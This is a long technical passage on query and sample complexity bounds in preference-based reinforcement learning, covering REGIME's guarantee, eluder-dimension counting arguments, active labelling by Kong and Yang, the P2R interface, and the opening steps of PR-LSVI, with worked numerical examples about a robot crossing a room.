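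The change of pair makes sense because comparing the careless crossing with staying put only tests whether thirty metres of progress outweigh two collisions. The answer gives little information about how much a person values either one alone, since someone who values both progress and safety highly could give the same answer as someone who values both only a little. The second comparison tests the value of distance without collisions, and the third tests the value of avoiding collisions at equal distance.

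The guarantee below requires λ to be at least the largest squared length, which is 13 here. With λ = 13, REGIME selects the first pair twice before selecting the second.

The rule doesn't account for how predictable an answer is. Suppose ten metres are worth 1 and a collision is worth −1. Staying put then has an average reward of 0, the careful crossing 3 and the careless crossing 1. For trajectories whose features equal these policies' averages, the answer is more predictable when staying put is compared with the careful crossing than with the careless one. The comparison with the careful crossing therefore carries less than a quarter as much weight, relative to the feature difference. REGIME can't use these weights because they depend on the unknown rewards, so its analysis gives every comparison the smallest possible weight, 1/κ.

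### From the returned policy to two sources of error

Zhan and colleagues first prove their guarantee for known dynamics, where the predicted features φ̂(π) equal the true expected features φ(π). Let π* be the best policy in Π and π̂ the policy that REGIME returns. Under the estimated weights π̂ does at least as well as π*, so ⟨φ(π*) − φ(π̂), θ̂⟩ is at most zero. Subtracting it from the true loss can only make the result larger:

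V(π*) − V(π̂) = ⟨φ(π*) − φ(π̂), θ⟩ ≤ ⟨φ(π*) − φ(π̂), θ − θ̂⟩.

An error in the weights therefore does harm only in a direction in which the two policies differ. If both collide equally often, it doesn't matter that the learner has misjudged the cost of a collision. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits the inner product into two factors,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ‖φ(π*) − φ(π̂)‖_{Σ⁻¹} · ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ,

where Σ is the final design matrix. The selection of pairs controls the first factor, which measures how badly the comparisons cover the difference between π* and π̂. The answers control the second, the error in the weights.

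### Bounding the worst-covered difference

REGIME selects its pairs without knowing π* or π̂, so the proof has to cover every pair of policies. It uses two facts. Adding a comparison never increases the norm of any difference, so the final norm for π* and π̂ is no larger than it was at any step n. And at step n it was no larger than the norm of x_n, because REGIME selected the largest one. Averaging over all N steps gives

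‖φ(π*) − φ(π̂)‖²_{Σ⁻¹} ≤ (1/N) · Σ_n ‖x_n‖²_{Σ_n⁻¹}.

The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum using the growth of the determinant. If λ is at least the largest squared length of a feature difference, every term y in the sum lies between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 2·log(1 + y). (The appendix omits the 2 here, but the lemma includes it.) The determinant grows by a factor of 1 + y at each step, so the logarithms add up to the logarithm of its total growth. For vectors with D entries, the sum of the logarithms is at most D·log(1 + N/D).

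D equals Hd in Zhan and colleagues' model, because they allow each of the H steps its own d weights. The result is

‖φ(π*) − φ(π̂)‖_{Σ⁻¹} ≤ √(2Hd·log(1 + N/(Hd))/N).

Selecting pairs more cleverly could remove little more than the logarithm. If λ is negligible and the chosen differences span all directions, their squared Σ⁻¹-norms, where Σ is the final matrix, sum to tr(Σ⁻¹Σ) = Hd. Their average is Hd/N, so at least one pair of policies has a squared norm of at least Hd/N, whichever N pairs the learner selects.

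### Bounding the error in the weights

For the second factor, Zhan and colleagues use a likelihood bound from Zhu and colleagues. People see actual trajectories, not averages, so the bound concerns the observed design matrix Σ̃, which is λI plus the outer products of the observed feature differences. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ̃ ≤ C·√(κ²(Hd + log(1/δ)) + λHB²),

where C is a constant and B bounds the length of the weight vector at each step. The last term allows for the regularization λ.

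The factor κ comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood. Randomness in the answers makes the gradient at the true weights nonzero, with size about √(Hd) in the norm of Σ̃⁻¹. The gradient is zero at the maximum, which is closer to the true weights when the curvature is larger. Since the slope of the link function is at least 1/κ, the curvature is at least Σ̃/κ, and the maximum is at most about κ√(Hd) from the true weights.

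Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the factor from κ to √κ by building the confidence set from likelihood ratios. With their bound, the number of comparisons in the proof for REGIME would scale with κ instead of κ². When the maximum trajectory reward is 1, that is about a fifth as many comparisons. Theorem 1 doesn't include this improvement.

The two factors still use different matrices. REGIME selects pairs by expected features, but one run of a policy may be unusual: a careful crossing may end in a collision. A lemma from Pacchiano and colleagues makes the connection:

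‖θ − θ̂‖²_Σ ≤ 2·‖θ − θ̂‖²_Σ̃ + C′·H³dR²B²·log(N/δ),

where C′ is another constant and R bounds the length of the feature vector at each step. On average, random variation between trajectories adds information, because the mean outer product of a random vector is at least as large as the outer product of its mean. The lemma's concentration argument then shows that an unlucky set of trajectories can remove at most about half of the expected information, apart from the logarithmic term. Running each selected policy only once is therefore enough.

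### Combining the bounds

Zhan and colleagues simplify the bound on the weight error to κBR·√(λH³d), up to constants and logarithms. Multiplying it by the coverage bound gives

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≲ √(Hd/N) · κBR·√(λH³d) = κBR·H²d·√(λ/N).

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for N gives λκ²B²R²H⁴d²/ε². One factor of d comes from the number of weights to estimate, and the other from the number of directions the comparisons must cover.

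If the dynamics are unknown, the predicted features of all N pairs contain errors, which add up in the design matrix. The proof shows that they increase the bound on the weight error by at most 2√(2N)·BRH²ε′. This grows with √N, but the coverage factor shrinks like 1/√N, so in the product N survives only inside a logarithm:

√(2Hd·log N/N) · 2√(2N)·BRH²ε′ = 4BR·√(H⁵d·log N)·ε′.

This calculation shows why the condition on ε′ during exploration is strict. Under that condition, the product is at most two thirds of ε, and the other terms containing ε′ are much smaller. If the model is inaccurate, asking more comparison queries can't compensate for it.

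The coverage step also allows REGIME to use plain maximum likelihood. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four actions in which, for a badly chosen distribution of pairs, the policy that looks best under the maximum-likelihood estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make. For data that someone else has already collected, they use a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the estimated value of choices that the data cover poorly. REGIME doesn't need pessimism because it selects the data itself and covers every difference between policies adequately.

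### Theorem 1 in full

The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that exploration delivers the accuracy ε′. It requires

- λ ≥ 4HR²,
- N ≥ Õ(λκ²B²R²H⁴d²·log(1/δ)/ε²),
- ε′ ≤ ε/(6BR·√(H⁵d·log N)).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy's value is within ε of the best value in Π. N doesn't depend on the size of Π, so Π may contain every policy that chooses its action from the current state and step. In that case, the returned policy is ε-optimal overall.

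The usual short form, κ²d²/ε², leaves out large factors that depend on H, B and R. With the smallest permitted λ, the number of comparisons grows like κ²B²R⁴H⁵d²/ε², and for a robot task with 200 steps, H⁵ is about 3 × 10¹¹. Part of this factor comes from the last simplification in the proof, which multiplies terms that the earlier inequalities only add. Keeping the sum gives about H²d²(κ² + H²B²R²)/ε². If R is 1 and B is 1/200, so that the total reward can't exceed 1, keeping the sum reduces the horizon and norm factors from the order of H³ (8 million) to the order of H² (40,000).

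The remaining H² depends on how we model the reward. If the reward weights are the same at every step, so that a collision always carries the same penalty, the learner can sum the features over the whole trajectory and estimate d weights instead of Hd. The same argument then gives about κ²d²/ε² with no power of H, as long as the total reward stays of order 1. This refinement is not in the theorem but follows from the same steps. It makes the short form a reasonable guide when the weights don't change during an episode.

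### The two costs side by side

For finite environments, the bounds on N_hum and N_env differ only by the dynamics term |S|²|A|d/ε², which accounts for the samples needed to explore with the method of Jin and colleagues. Both bounds contain κ²d²/ε² because the agent has to produce every trajectory that people watch.

Take 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 features, a target accuracy of 0.1 and a maximum trajectory reward of 1. Without constants and logarithms, the calculation is:

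- κ = 2 + e + 1/e ≈ 5.1;
- comparisons: κ²d²/ε² ≈ 25.9 × 400/0.01 ≈ 10⁶;
- trajectories: |S|²|A|d/ε² = 10⁶ × 10 × 20/0.01 = 2 × 10¹⁰.

The agent has to act about 19,000 times as often as a person has to answer. In the coupled algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, the number of comparisons would also be 2 × 10¹⁰.

The absolute numbers are not informative because the proof contains large constants, such as the 84 in the lemma that links expected and observed features. This calculation is therefore not a good reason to plan for a million questions. The ratio is more useful because many of the omitted factors cancel. With λ = 4HR², the comparison bound contains B²R⁴H⁵. Substituting the condition on ε′ into the exploration bound, |S|²|A|/ε′², gives a factor of B²R²H⁵. These factors are equal when R = 1, and the exploration bound has at least one more power of H. The ratio doesn't change with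 ε, since both bounds grow like 1/ε².

Much of the saving disappears if the learner knows no useful features. With one feature per state-action pair (a one-hot encoding), d rises from 20 to 10,000 in the example. The comparison bound becomes 2.6 × 10¹¹ and the dynamics term 10¹³, so their ratio falls from about 19,000 to 39. If the maximum trajectory reward also rises from 1 to 4, κ² exceeds the number of states. The reward term then dominates both bounds, and they no longer show a substantial saving.

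Decoupling comparison queries from environment samples therefore depends on having a description of the reward that is much smaller than the environment, which REGIME assumes is given.

### The version for linear environments

Theorem 1 also covers low-rank environments, because exploration methods for them return a sufficiently accurate model. In these environments, transition probabilities are inner products of two vectors that the learner may not know. Applying the same methods directly to linear Markov decision processes, where the features are known, could reintroduce a dependence on |S|. REGIME-lin avoids this by predicting only the expected features.

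With the horizon and norm factors included, its guarantee asks for

K ≥ Õ(H⁹B²R⁴d⁵·log(𝒩/δ)/ε²)

exploration episodes, where 𝒩 again measures the size of the policy class. Of these factors, d³H⁶ comes from the exploration method of Wang and colleagues for linear environments. The other d²H³ comes from the accuracy that REGIME-lin needs. Errors in the d predicted features at each of H steps can add up to H√d times a single error, and the coverage factor contributes another √(Hd). Exploration must therefore be more accurate by a factor of H^(3/2)·d, and the number of episodes grows with the square of that.

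Unlike N, K depends on the policy class. A class with every possible policy would be too large, but a small class might not contain a good policy. Zhan and colleagues resolve this with log-linear policies, which choose actions with probability

π_h(a|s) ∝ exp(⟨ζ_h, φ_h(s,a)⟩), where ‖ζ_h‖ ≤ W.

A large W allows nearly deterministic choices. With

W = (B + (H + ε)√d)·H·log|A|/ε,

the best log-linear policy is within ε of the best policy of any kind. The proof adds a small bonus for randomness to the reward. In a linear environment, the best policy for this modified reward is exactly log-linear, and the bonus changes no policy's value by more than ε. The final policy is then within 2ε of the overall optimum.

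For this class, log 𝒩 is at most Hd·log(12WR/ε′), where ε′ here is the resolution of the approximation. It must be extremely fine because the proof allows for a small change in the policy to grow by a factor of √(dK) at each step of the backward regression, so the logarithm contributes another factor of H. Substitution gives about d⁶H¹¹/ε² exploration episodes, up to norm bounds and logarithms.

For 20 features and an accuracy of 0.1, d⁶/ε² is 6.4 × 10⁹ and κ²d²/ε² is about a million. Their ratio, d⁴/κ², is about 6,200 and stays the same even if the environment has a billion states. Zhan and colleagues describe REGIME-lin as the first preference-based algorithm for linear Markov decision processes with a polynomial bound that doesn't depend on |S|. Because the bound contains large powers of d and H, the algorithm is more a demonstration of what is possible than a practical method.

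### Many rewards from one set of trajectories

One set of trajectories can serve many people whose rewards are linear in the same features, provided that the bounds on weights and total reward hold for each of them. The learner still needs a separate set of N answers from each person, because one person's choices give no information about anyone else's weights unless we assume that people resemble each other. If the guarantee has to hold for all M people at once, log(1/δ) becomes log(M/δ), a small increase.

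In the example with 20 features, 100 people would give about 100 million answers in total, but the agent would still collect its 2 × 10¹⁰ pairs of trajectories only once. The coupled algorithm would have to repeat both the exploration and the comparisons for each person, because its choice of what to explore next depends on earlier answers. With about 19,000 people, REGIME would need as many comparisons in total as trajectory pairs.

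Because everyone gets the same list of pairs, REGIME also can't shorten the questionnaire for a person whose preferences turn out to be simple. If someone's first few hundred answers make it clear that they care only about collisions, they still receive all N questions.

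## Counting queries by eluder dimension when the reward is not linear

REGIME can choose its comparisons in advance because it assumes the reward is linear in known features. Many plausible rewards don't have this form, such as when a person wants the robot to stop on one particular tile and cares about nothing else. For such rewards, the learner needs another way to tell whether earlier answers already settle a new question. Most of the theory uses the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy (2013) proposed in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* as a measure of how well observed values predict unobserved ones.

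### When old answers settle a new question

Let F be a class of functions, each of which assigns a number to every possible question. One of them describes the person, and the learner doesn't know which. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, state the definition in two steps. A question x is ε-independent of earlier questions x₁, …, x_n if F contains two functions f and g with

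√( Σ (f(x_i) − g(x_i))² ) ≤ ε but f(x) − g(x) > ε.

A question x is ε-independent of the questions the learner has already asked if two candidates in F almost agree on all of those questions but clearly disagree about x. If no such pair exists, x is ε-dependent on the earlier questions, and asking it would reveal little. The eluder dimension dim(F, ε) is the length of the longest sequence in which every question is ε′-independent of the ones before it, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε.

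For linear functions of d features, eluder independence is close to ordinary linear independence. If a robot's reward is linear in distance and collisions, exact answers to two linearly independent questions determine all the others. Tolerating errors of size ε adds a logarithmic factor, as an example with one feature shows. Let the candidates be f(x) = wx with |w| ≤ R and 0 < x ≤ 1. A new question x can be independent of the earlier ones only if x² exceeds the sum of their squares, so each independent question more than doubles that sum. The sum starts above (ε/2R)² and is still below 1 before the last question, so there can be at most about 2·log₂(2R/ε) questions. For d features, *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li et al., 2021) gives upper and lower bounds, both of order d·log(R/ε).

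Now suppose the person wants the robot to stop on one of n tiles, so each candidate function is 1 at one tile and 0 elsewhere. Naming the right function takes only log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million tiles. But if the learner asks about a tile and hears "no", it rules out only one candidate, and the rest still agree on every tile it has asked about, so the eluder dimension is n − 1. Russo and Van Roy use a continuous version, in which the target is a random point between 0 and 1, to show that for some classes every algorithm loses T on average over T rounds, the most it could lose.

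| Functions in the class | How many | Eluder dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear in d features, weight vector of length at most R | Infinitely many | About d·log(R/ε) |
| 1 at one of n points, 0 elsewhere | n | n − 1 |
| 0 below a threshold, 1 from there on, on n points | n + 1 | n |
| Parity of a hidden subset of d bits | 2^d | At most d |
| One rectified linear unit with d inputs | Infinitely many | At least (R/4ε)^(d/2) |

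The entries for two-valued functions assume a small ε. The eluder dimension depends on the worst order of questions, so it can overstate how many questions a careful learner needs. In the threshold class, a learner who asks about the points from left to right may rule out only one threshold with each answer, but a learner who halves the range each time finds the right threshold in about log₂ n noise-free questions.

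Li and colleagues use the last two classes to compare the eluder dimension with the number of features needed in a generalized linear model, which passes a linear function through a fixed increasing curve. Parities need at least about 2^(d/2) features in such a model, but their eluder dimension is at most d because they are linear functions in arithmetic modulo 2. The theory therefore covers some classes that no generalized linear model with few features can represent.

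By contrast, a rectified linear unit, max(0, ⟨θ, x⟩ + b), has only d + 1 parameters but a very large eluder dimension. It can be zero everywhere except in a small region around one direction, so the class contains something like the tile example with a huge number of tiles. With 10 inputs, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound on the eluder dimension is about 10 million. Neural-network reward models usually contain many of these units, so a query bound that depends on their eluder dimension is too large to be of much use.

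### How often uncertainty can exceed a threshold

People's answers are noisy, so the learner can only narrow the candidates to those that fit the answers about as well as the best one. Russo and Van Roy build this confidence set around the least-squares fit. They show that a wrong function can fit the answers better than the true one only if the two nearly agree on the questions asked so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, their squared differences on those questions then sum to at most 8s²·log(1/δ), where s measures the noise.

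Applying this to all candidates at once gives a confidence set whose squared radius β² has order log(|F|/δ) for a finite class. For d linear features, β² is about d·log(t/δ) after t questions. The log n from the tile example therefore enters the analysis as the allowance for noise. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) makes the same distinction for finite classes, where the number of functions controls the size of the confidence set and the eluder dimension measures how hard it is to explore.

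Define the width of a question as the largest disagreement about it between two functions whose squared differences on all earlier questions add up to at most β². Kong and Yang prove the following counting lemma, adapting an argument of Russo and Van Roy. The number of questions whose width exceeds u at the moment the learner asks them is at most

(β²/u² + 1) · dim(F, u).

The proof sorts these questions into groups.

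1. Suppose there are L such questions, and write D for dim(F, u). Prepare N empty groups, where N is the largest whole number below L/D.
2. Take the questions in the order in which the learner asked them. Put each into the first group whose present members it is u-independent of. No group can hold more than D questions, because each member is independent of the members before it.
3. Together the groups hold at most ND questions, which is fewer than L. So some question x fits into none of them and is u-dependent on all N groups.
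4. The width of x exceeded u, so two functions differ by more than u at x although their squared differences on all earlier questions add up to at most β².
5. If these squared differences added up to u² or less on any one group, the two functions could not differ by more than u at x. Every group therefore contributes more than u² to the total, which gives Nu² < β².
6. Since N is at least L/D − 1, rearranging gives the bound on L.

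The elliptical potential lemma served the same purpose for REGIME. The two arguments are closely related because, in a linear class, the width of a question is β times the norm that REGIME maximizes, apart from the regularization. The counting lemma doesn't use features, and it holds for any order of questions. The number of uncertain questions can grow with the length of the agent's exploration only through the logarithm in β².

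### Labelling the points with the widest disagreement

Kong and Yang use this lemma to select queries after reward-free exploration. Their queries are good-or-bad labels of single state-action pairs, not comparisons, so their bound isn't directly comparable with N_hum.

In their model the true reward of each state-action pair z is either 0 or 1. The person answers "good" with probability f*(z), and the reward is 1 exactly when this probability is above one half. The learner knows a class F that contains f*. It also relies on a margin Δ > 0 such that

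|f*(z) − ½| > Δ for every state-action pair.

If an expert gives the right answer at least 80% of the time, for example, Δ is about 0.3.

Exploration leaves a pool of recorded state-action pairs for each of the H steps of an episode. The learner handles each step separately.

1. Compute the width of every pair in the pool.
2. Select the pair with the largest width and add it to the list of queries.
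3. Update the widths and repeat until the list contains N queries.
4. Send the whole list to the person, who labels each pair good or bad.
5. Fit a function to the labels by least squares, and round it to a nearby member of a finite grid of functions that approximates F to within Δ/2.
6. Set the reward to 1 where the rounded function is above one half, and to 0 elsewhere.

As in REGIME, the rule selects pairs without using any answers, so the person can label them all in one batch. The rule may select the same pair several times, and the repeated labels are independent under the model. A real person would probably repeat the earlier answer, and then the extra labels would add no information.

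The required N follows from the counting lemma with u = Δ/2. Widths never grow and the learner always selects the widest pair, so if any pair in the pool still had a width above Δ/2 at the end, every selected pair had a width above Δ/2 when the learner selected it. This is impossible once N exceeds (4β²/Δ² + 1)·dim(F, Δ/2). The fitted function is then within Δ/2 of f* on the whole pool, and rounding adds at most another Δ/2. Since f* is more than Δ away from one half, every pair in the pool gets the correct reward.

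The squared radius β² is itself proportional to the complexity of F, up to logarithms, so the total over all steps is

Õ(H·dim(F)²/Δ²) labels.

dim(F) is the larger of two quantities, one based on the eluder dimension and the other on the covering number. Kong and Yang bound it by a multiple of d for linear and generalized linear classes. Their formal definition divides both quantities by log(1/ε) and lets ε go to zero, so dim(F) is 0 for every finite class. For these classes, the bound makes sense only if dim(F, Δ/2) and log|F| replace its two factors.

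If the learner doesn't know Δ, it can try ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and accept a guess when all fitted probabilities in the pool are far enough from one half. This adds only logarithmic factors. The person can also choose among n + 1 evenly spaced grades instead of two labels. The formula stays the same, but Δ now measures the distance to the nearest boundary between grades. These boundaries are 1/n apart, so Δ must be below 1/(2n), and the bound grows at least as fast as n².

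### Correct rewards outside the pool

A good policy may visit state-action pairs that the exploration never recorded. This matters little in a finite environment, because the planner assigns the highest possible value to unvisited pairs and exploration makes them rare. The number of episodes is about H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε. The leading term has only one factor of S, as it does for any reward that stays fixed during exploration.

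In a linear environment most state-action pairs are new, so the learned reward has to be correct on pairs that nobody labelled. REGIME avoids this difficulty because its reward is linear, but cutting a linear function off at one half makes it nonlinear. Kong and Yang therefore assume that the features that determine the dynamics are non-negative. Each transition then works as if the agent first moved to one of d hidden states, with probabilities that depend on its current state and action, and that hidden state generated the next visible state.

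Every visit to a hidden state provides a fresh sample from the same distribution of next states. A reward function that is correct on m such samples is wrong on new ones with probability of order (log of the number of candidate rewards)/m, by a standard result from supervised learning. This argument fails when features can be negative, because the weights are then no longer probabilities.

The learner also replaces the recorded actions with random ones before it selects queries, so that the labels cover actions the explorer avoided. The resulting exploration bound is A²d⁵·dim(F)³·H⁴/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The number of labels stays at H·dim(F)²/Δ², which contains neither the number of states nor the dimension d of the dynamics.

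The method also works with recordings that someone else collected. For finite environments, Kong and Yang select labels in the same way and then plan with pessimistic value estimates. With high probability the loss is at most

2H·√(S·log(SAHK/δ)) · E[ Σ_h 1/√(N_h(s_h, a_h) + 1) ],

where K is the number of recorded episodes, N_h counts how often they contain a pair at step h, and the expectation follows the best policy. The label bound doesn't change. If the recordings never show the best route, however, the loss bound remains large and more labels can't reduce it.

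### Why the number of labels does not depend on ε

REGIME needs about 1/ε² comparisons, but Kong and Yang's label bound doesn't contain ε. The difference comes from the margin. Once the learner knows which side of one half each probability is on, the rewards of the recorded pairs are exactly right. A smaller ε then requires a better model of the dynamics, which the agent can learn without more labels from the person.

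Kong and Yang also consider what happens without a fixed margin. They assume instead that, under any policy, the probability of meeting a pair with f* within x of one half is below c·x^α, where α is at most 1. With K episodes of exploration they set Δ = (cK)^(−1/α), so that the pool contains very few ambiguous pairs. The label bound then has order

H·dim(F)²·(cK)^(2/α).

This bound grows at least as fast as K², although the recordings contain only HK state-action pairs. After substituting for K, it depends on the complexity of the dynamics and on ε, growing at least as fast as 1/ε⁴ even when α = 1. The bound therefore no longer separates comparison queries from environment samples, though a less cautious choice of Δ might give a better one.

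A fixed margin is plausible for some labels. For comparisons it fails almost automatically. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability is more than Δ away from one half only if the two total rewards differ by more than

log( (½ + Δ)/(½ − Δ) ).

For Δ = 0.05 this is about 0.2. If total rewards lie between 0 and 3, any 16 trajectories include a pair whose rewards differ by less than that, which violates the assumption. Two careful crossings of the same room may have nearly the same reward, and the person's choice between them is then close to random.

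The learner could leave out such pairs only if it already knew which ones they were. Knowing which option is better in every clear comparison would not be enough, because the learner must also weigh a chance of an excellent crossing against the certainty of a mediocre one. It therefore needs to know how large the reward differences are, and a more accurate policy generally requires more answers.

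### A simulation with 70 state-action pairs

Kong and Yang tested their method on random environments with two steps per episode and 20 states, with 10 actions at the first step and 3 at the second. The probability of the answer "good" was linear in five features. They simulated the answers, removed states that violated the chosen margin, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Their baseline drew queries uniformly from the same exploration data.

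| Goal or setting | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Policy within 0.02 of the best, Δ = 0.05 | About 70 queries with active selection, about 200 with random selection |
| Policy within 0.01 of the best, Δ = 0.05 | About 150 queries and 2,000 environment steps |
| 100 queries, Δ = 0.02 | Average loss 0.05 |
| 100 queries, Δ = 0.05 | Average loss 0.02 |
| 100 queries, Δ = 0.1 | Average loss 0.005 |

The comparison with random selection is the most informative result, because both versions used the same kind of exploration data and the same reward model. Choosing the points with the widest disagreement reduced the number of labels by almost two thirds. The ratio of 150 queries to 2,000 environment steps is less impressive, because 150 queries are enough to label every state-action pair twice. Every episode starts in the same state, so the environment has at most 10 + 20 × 3 = 70 such pairs.

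The simulation also shows how loose the theorem's bound is. For five features and Δ = 0.05, H·dim(F)²/Δ² is 2 × 25/0.0025 = 20,000 labels even without constants and logarithms, over a hundred times what the learner needed. The results confirm that a larger margin makes the problem easier, but they can't show how the number of labels grows in larger environments or when real people provide the labels.

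### From labels to reward differences

Comparisons require a different class of functions. If 𝓡 is the class of possible rewards, a comparison provides information about a member of

𝓓 = { (τ₁, τ₀) ↦ r(τ₁) − r(τ₀) : r in 𝓡 }.

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses this class for one-step decisions. When the reward is linear, the functions in 𝓓 are linear in the feature differences and still have d weights, so the eluder dimension of 𝓓 is about d.

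The counting lemma then shows how many comparisons determine the reward differences in a given pool of trajectory pairs. An error in a preference probability corresponds to an error up to κ times as large in the reward difference, which multiplies β² by κ². With the threshold u set to ε, the number of comparisons has order

κ²·log 𝒩·dim(𝓓, ε)/ε²,

where 𝒩 is a covering number of 𝓡. For linear rewards both log 𝒩 and the eluder dimension are about d, which reproduces REGIME's κ²d²/ε². For other rewards the formula shows which two properties of the class matter. It only concerns pairs in the pool, however. A guarantee for the final policy also requires the pool to represent what other policies would do, and this was the reason for the non-negative features above.

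We could also apply the eluder dimension to the preference probabilities themselves, as Chen and colleagues do for PbOP. Their bound on the eluder dimension of generalized linear models contains the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest slopes of the link function. For the logistic curve this ratio is κ/4, so with total rewards up to 3 the bound is about 31 times as large as for a linear class. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 lower bound by Bakhtiari and colleagues, according to which eluder dimensions of this kind must grow to some extent with κ. They propose a version that takes the local slope into account and removes κ from the leading term of the regret. Their algorithm receives a comparison in every round, so this improves the regret but doesn't reduce the number of queries per round.

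Outside linear classes, taking differences can increase the eluder dimension considerably. Wang and colleagues study a learner that compares every trajectory with one fixed reference τ₀. It learns r(τ) − r(τ₀), which is the reward plus an unknown constant, so they analyse the class 𝓡̄ of all rewards in 𝓡 with a constant between −H and 0 added. In the linear case the constant acts as one more feature, and the eluder dimension is still only about d + 1, up to a logarithm. For a general class with total rewards between 0 and H, they prove

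dim(𝓡̄, ε) ≤ O( H·dim(𝓡, ε/2)^1.5 / ε ).

The proof takes a long independent sequence for 𝓡̄ and sorts its members into groups with nearly equal constants. Subtracting the constant within a group of k members gives an almost independent sequence for 𝓡, which limits k to a multiple of dim(𝓡, ε/2). Small differences between the constants add up over the group, so each group can only cover a range of about ε/√k. Covering all constants takes about H√k/ε groups, and multiplying by k gives the exponent 1.5.

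An invented example shows that the factor 1/ε can actually occur. Suppose there are 29 possible people and 29 routes, plus a reference route. Person i gives every route a basic reward of i/10 and adds a bonus of 0.05 for route i. The basic rewards are far enough apart that one exact numerical rating would identify the person. At scales just below 0.05, the eluder dimension of the 29 reward functions is at most 3. A comparison cancels the basic reward and leaves only the bonus, so the learner faces the tile problem again, with an eluder dimension of at least 28. If we halve the rewards and the scale to fit twice as many people into the same range, the dimension for ratings stays at 3 or less while the dimension for comparisons doubles.

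The increase disappears if every candidate in 𝓡 gives the reference trajectory the same reward. For instance, if every candidate gives a reward of 0 to a robot that never moves, comparing a crossing with standing still measures the reward of the crossing directly. Otherwise the general bound can be very large. With H = 200, ε = 0.1 and an eluder dimension of 10 for the rewards, it allows 𝓡̄ an eluder dimension of about 63,000, even without its constant. Wang and colleagues ask for a comparison only when the remaining candidates disagree by more than a threshold, and their query bound grows with the square of the eluder dimension of 𝓡̄. Substituting the general bound gives the cubic dependence on the complexity of the reward class that P-OMLE avoids, and an additional factor of H²/ε².

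## Asking only when earlier answers leave doubt

REGIME and the labelling method of Kong and Yang both fix every question before a person answers any. The alternative is to decide after each episode whether to ask about the new pair of recordings, while the agent keeps learning in the environment. The learner checks how much the reward functions that fit the earlier answers disagree about the pair. If they disagree by more than a query threshold u, a person compares the recordings. Otherwise, the learner relies on its own prediction, and the episode still improves its knowledge of the dynamics. By the counting lemma for the eluder dimension, the disagreement can exceed u only a limited number of times, almost regardless of how long the agent acts.

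### An interface that supplies rewards

Wang and colleagues put this rule between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm runs as if the environment provided rewards. Each time it needs a trajectory's reward, a preference-to-reward interface (P2R) supplies an estimate.

The agent first runs a random policy once to record a reference trajectory τ₀. The interface starts with every reward in the class 𝓡 as a candidate and handles each new trajectory τ as follows.

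1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
2. Otherwise it computes the largest disagreement between two candidates about r(τ) − r(τ₀).
3. If the disagreement is below u, it returns the value that any one of the candidates gives. Nobody answers a question.
4. If the disagreement is u or more, people compare τ with τ₀ m times. The interface takes the share of comparisons that τ won, inverts the link function to turn this share into a reward difference, and returns the result.
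5. It then discards every candidate whose squared errors on all the labels from step 4 add up to more than u²/16.

The threshold u equals g(ε), the largest reward error the learning algorithm can tolerate while still returning an ε-optimal policy. In a finite environment, an algorithm with target accuracy ε/2 can tolerate errors of ε/(4H).

Let d_R be the eluder dimension, at scale u/2, of the rewards with an unknown constant added. Whenever people have to compare a trajectory, two candidates differ on it by at least u, so at least one of them is wrong by at least u/2. That candidate nearly agrees with the true reward on every trajectory people compared earlier, because step 5 would otherwise have discarded it. The new trajectory is therefore independent of the earlier ones in the eluder sense, so people compare at most d_R trajectories.

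The number of repeats m follows from the accuracy each label needs. Errors in up to d_R labels add up in step 5 and could eliminate the true reward, so each label must be accurate to about u/√d_R. The average of m answers has an error of about 1/√m, and inverting the link function multiplies this error by up to κ. Hence m is about d_R·κ²/u², and the total is

N_hum = Õ(d_R²κ²/g(ε)²).

One factor of d_R counts the trajectories people compare with τ₀, and the other comes from the accuracy of each label. The number of episodes doesn't appear because the interface can predict the labels of all other trajectories, however many there are. N_env is the number of environment samples the learning algorithm would need with real rewards and the same tolerance.

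This separation depends on the learning algorithm's error tolerance, g(ε). Wang and colleagues show how to make any algorithm tolerate errors of about 1/N_env, but substituting this for g(ε) gives d_R²κ²N_env² comparisons, far more than asking in every episode. The interface therefore needs a learning algorithm whose tolerance doesn't shrink as the environment grows.

UCBVI-BF, an algorithm for finite environments, meets this condition. It needs H³SA/ε² episodes, and with a tolerance of order ε/H the interface needs H²d_R²κ²/ε² comparisons. For the robot with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 200 steps, κ is about 5.1 if people compare single state-action pairs with rewards between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on episodes is then about 770 times the bound on comparisons if 10 features describe the reward. With one feature per state-action pair, the bound on comparisons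 is about 1,300 times the bound on episodes.

When people compare whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues use a learning algorithm with a tolerance of about ε/√d_R. This tolerance leads to the cubic query bound that P-OMLE improves on.

The repeated queries are the least realistic part of the method. With d_R = 10, κ = 5.1 and g(ε) = 0.1, the interface queries at most 10 trajectories, but people must compare each one with τ₀ about 26,000 times, and the constants in the proof multiply this by more than a thousand. Independent answers would have to come from different people, and their answers help only if they all share the same reward.

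The fixed reference also becomes less useful as the agent improves. A random policy may leave the robot stuck against a wall. Nearly everyone will prefer any successful crossing to that, so the answers contain little information about which crossing is better.

### A test with randomly drawn rewards

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, instead compare each new policy with the one from the previous round. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, assumes a linear Markov decision process. Each round runs as follows.

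1. Fit the reward weights θ̂ to the earlier answers by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw random weights from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance σ_r²Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the design matrix and σ_r sets the amount of noise.
3. Compute a policy for these weights by working backwards from the last step with least-squares regression. Add random noise to the estimates of future reward as well.
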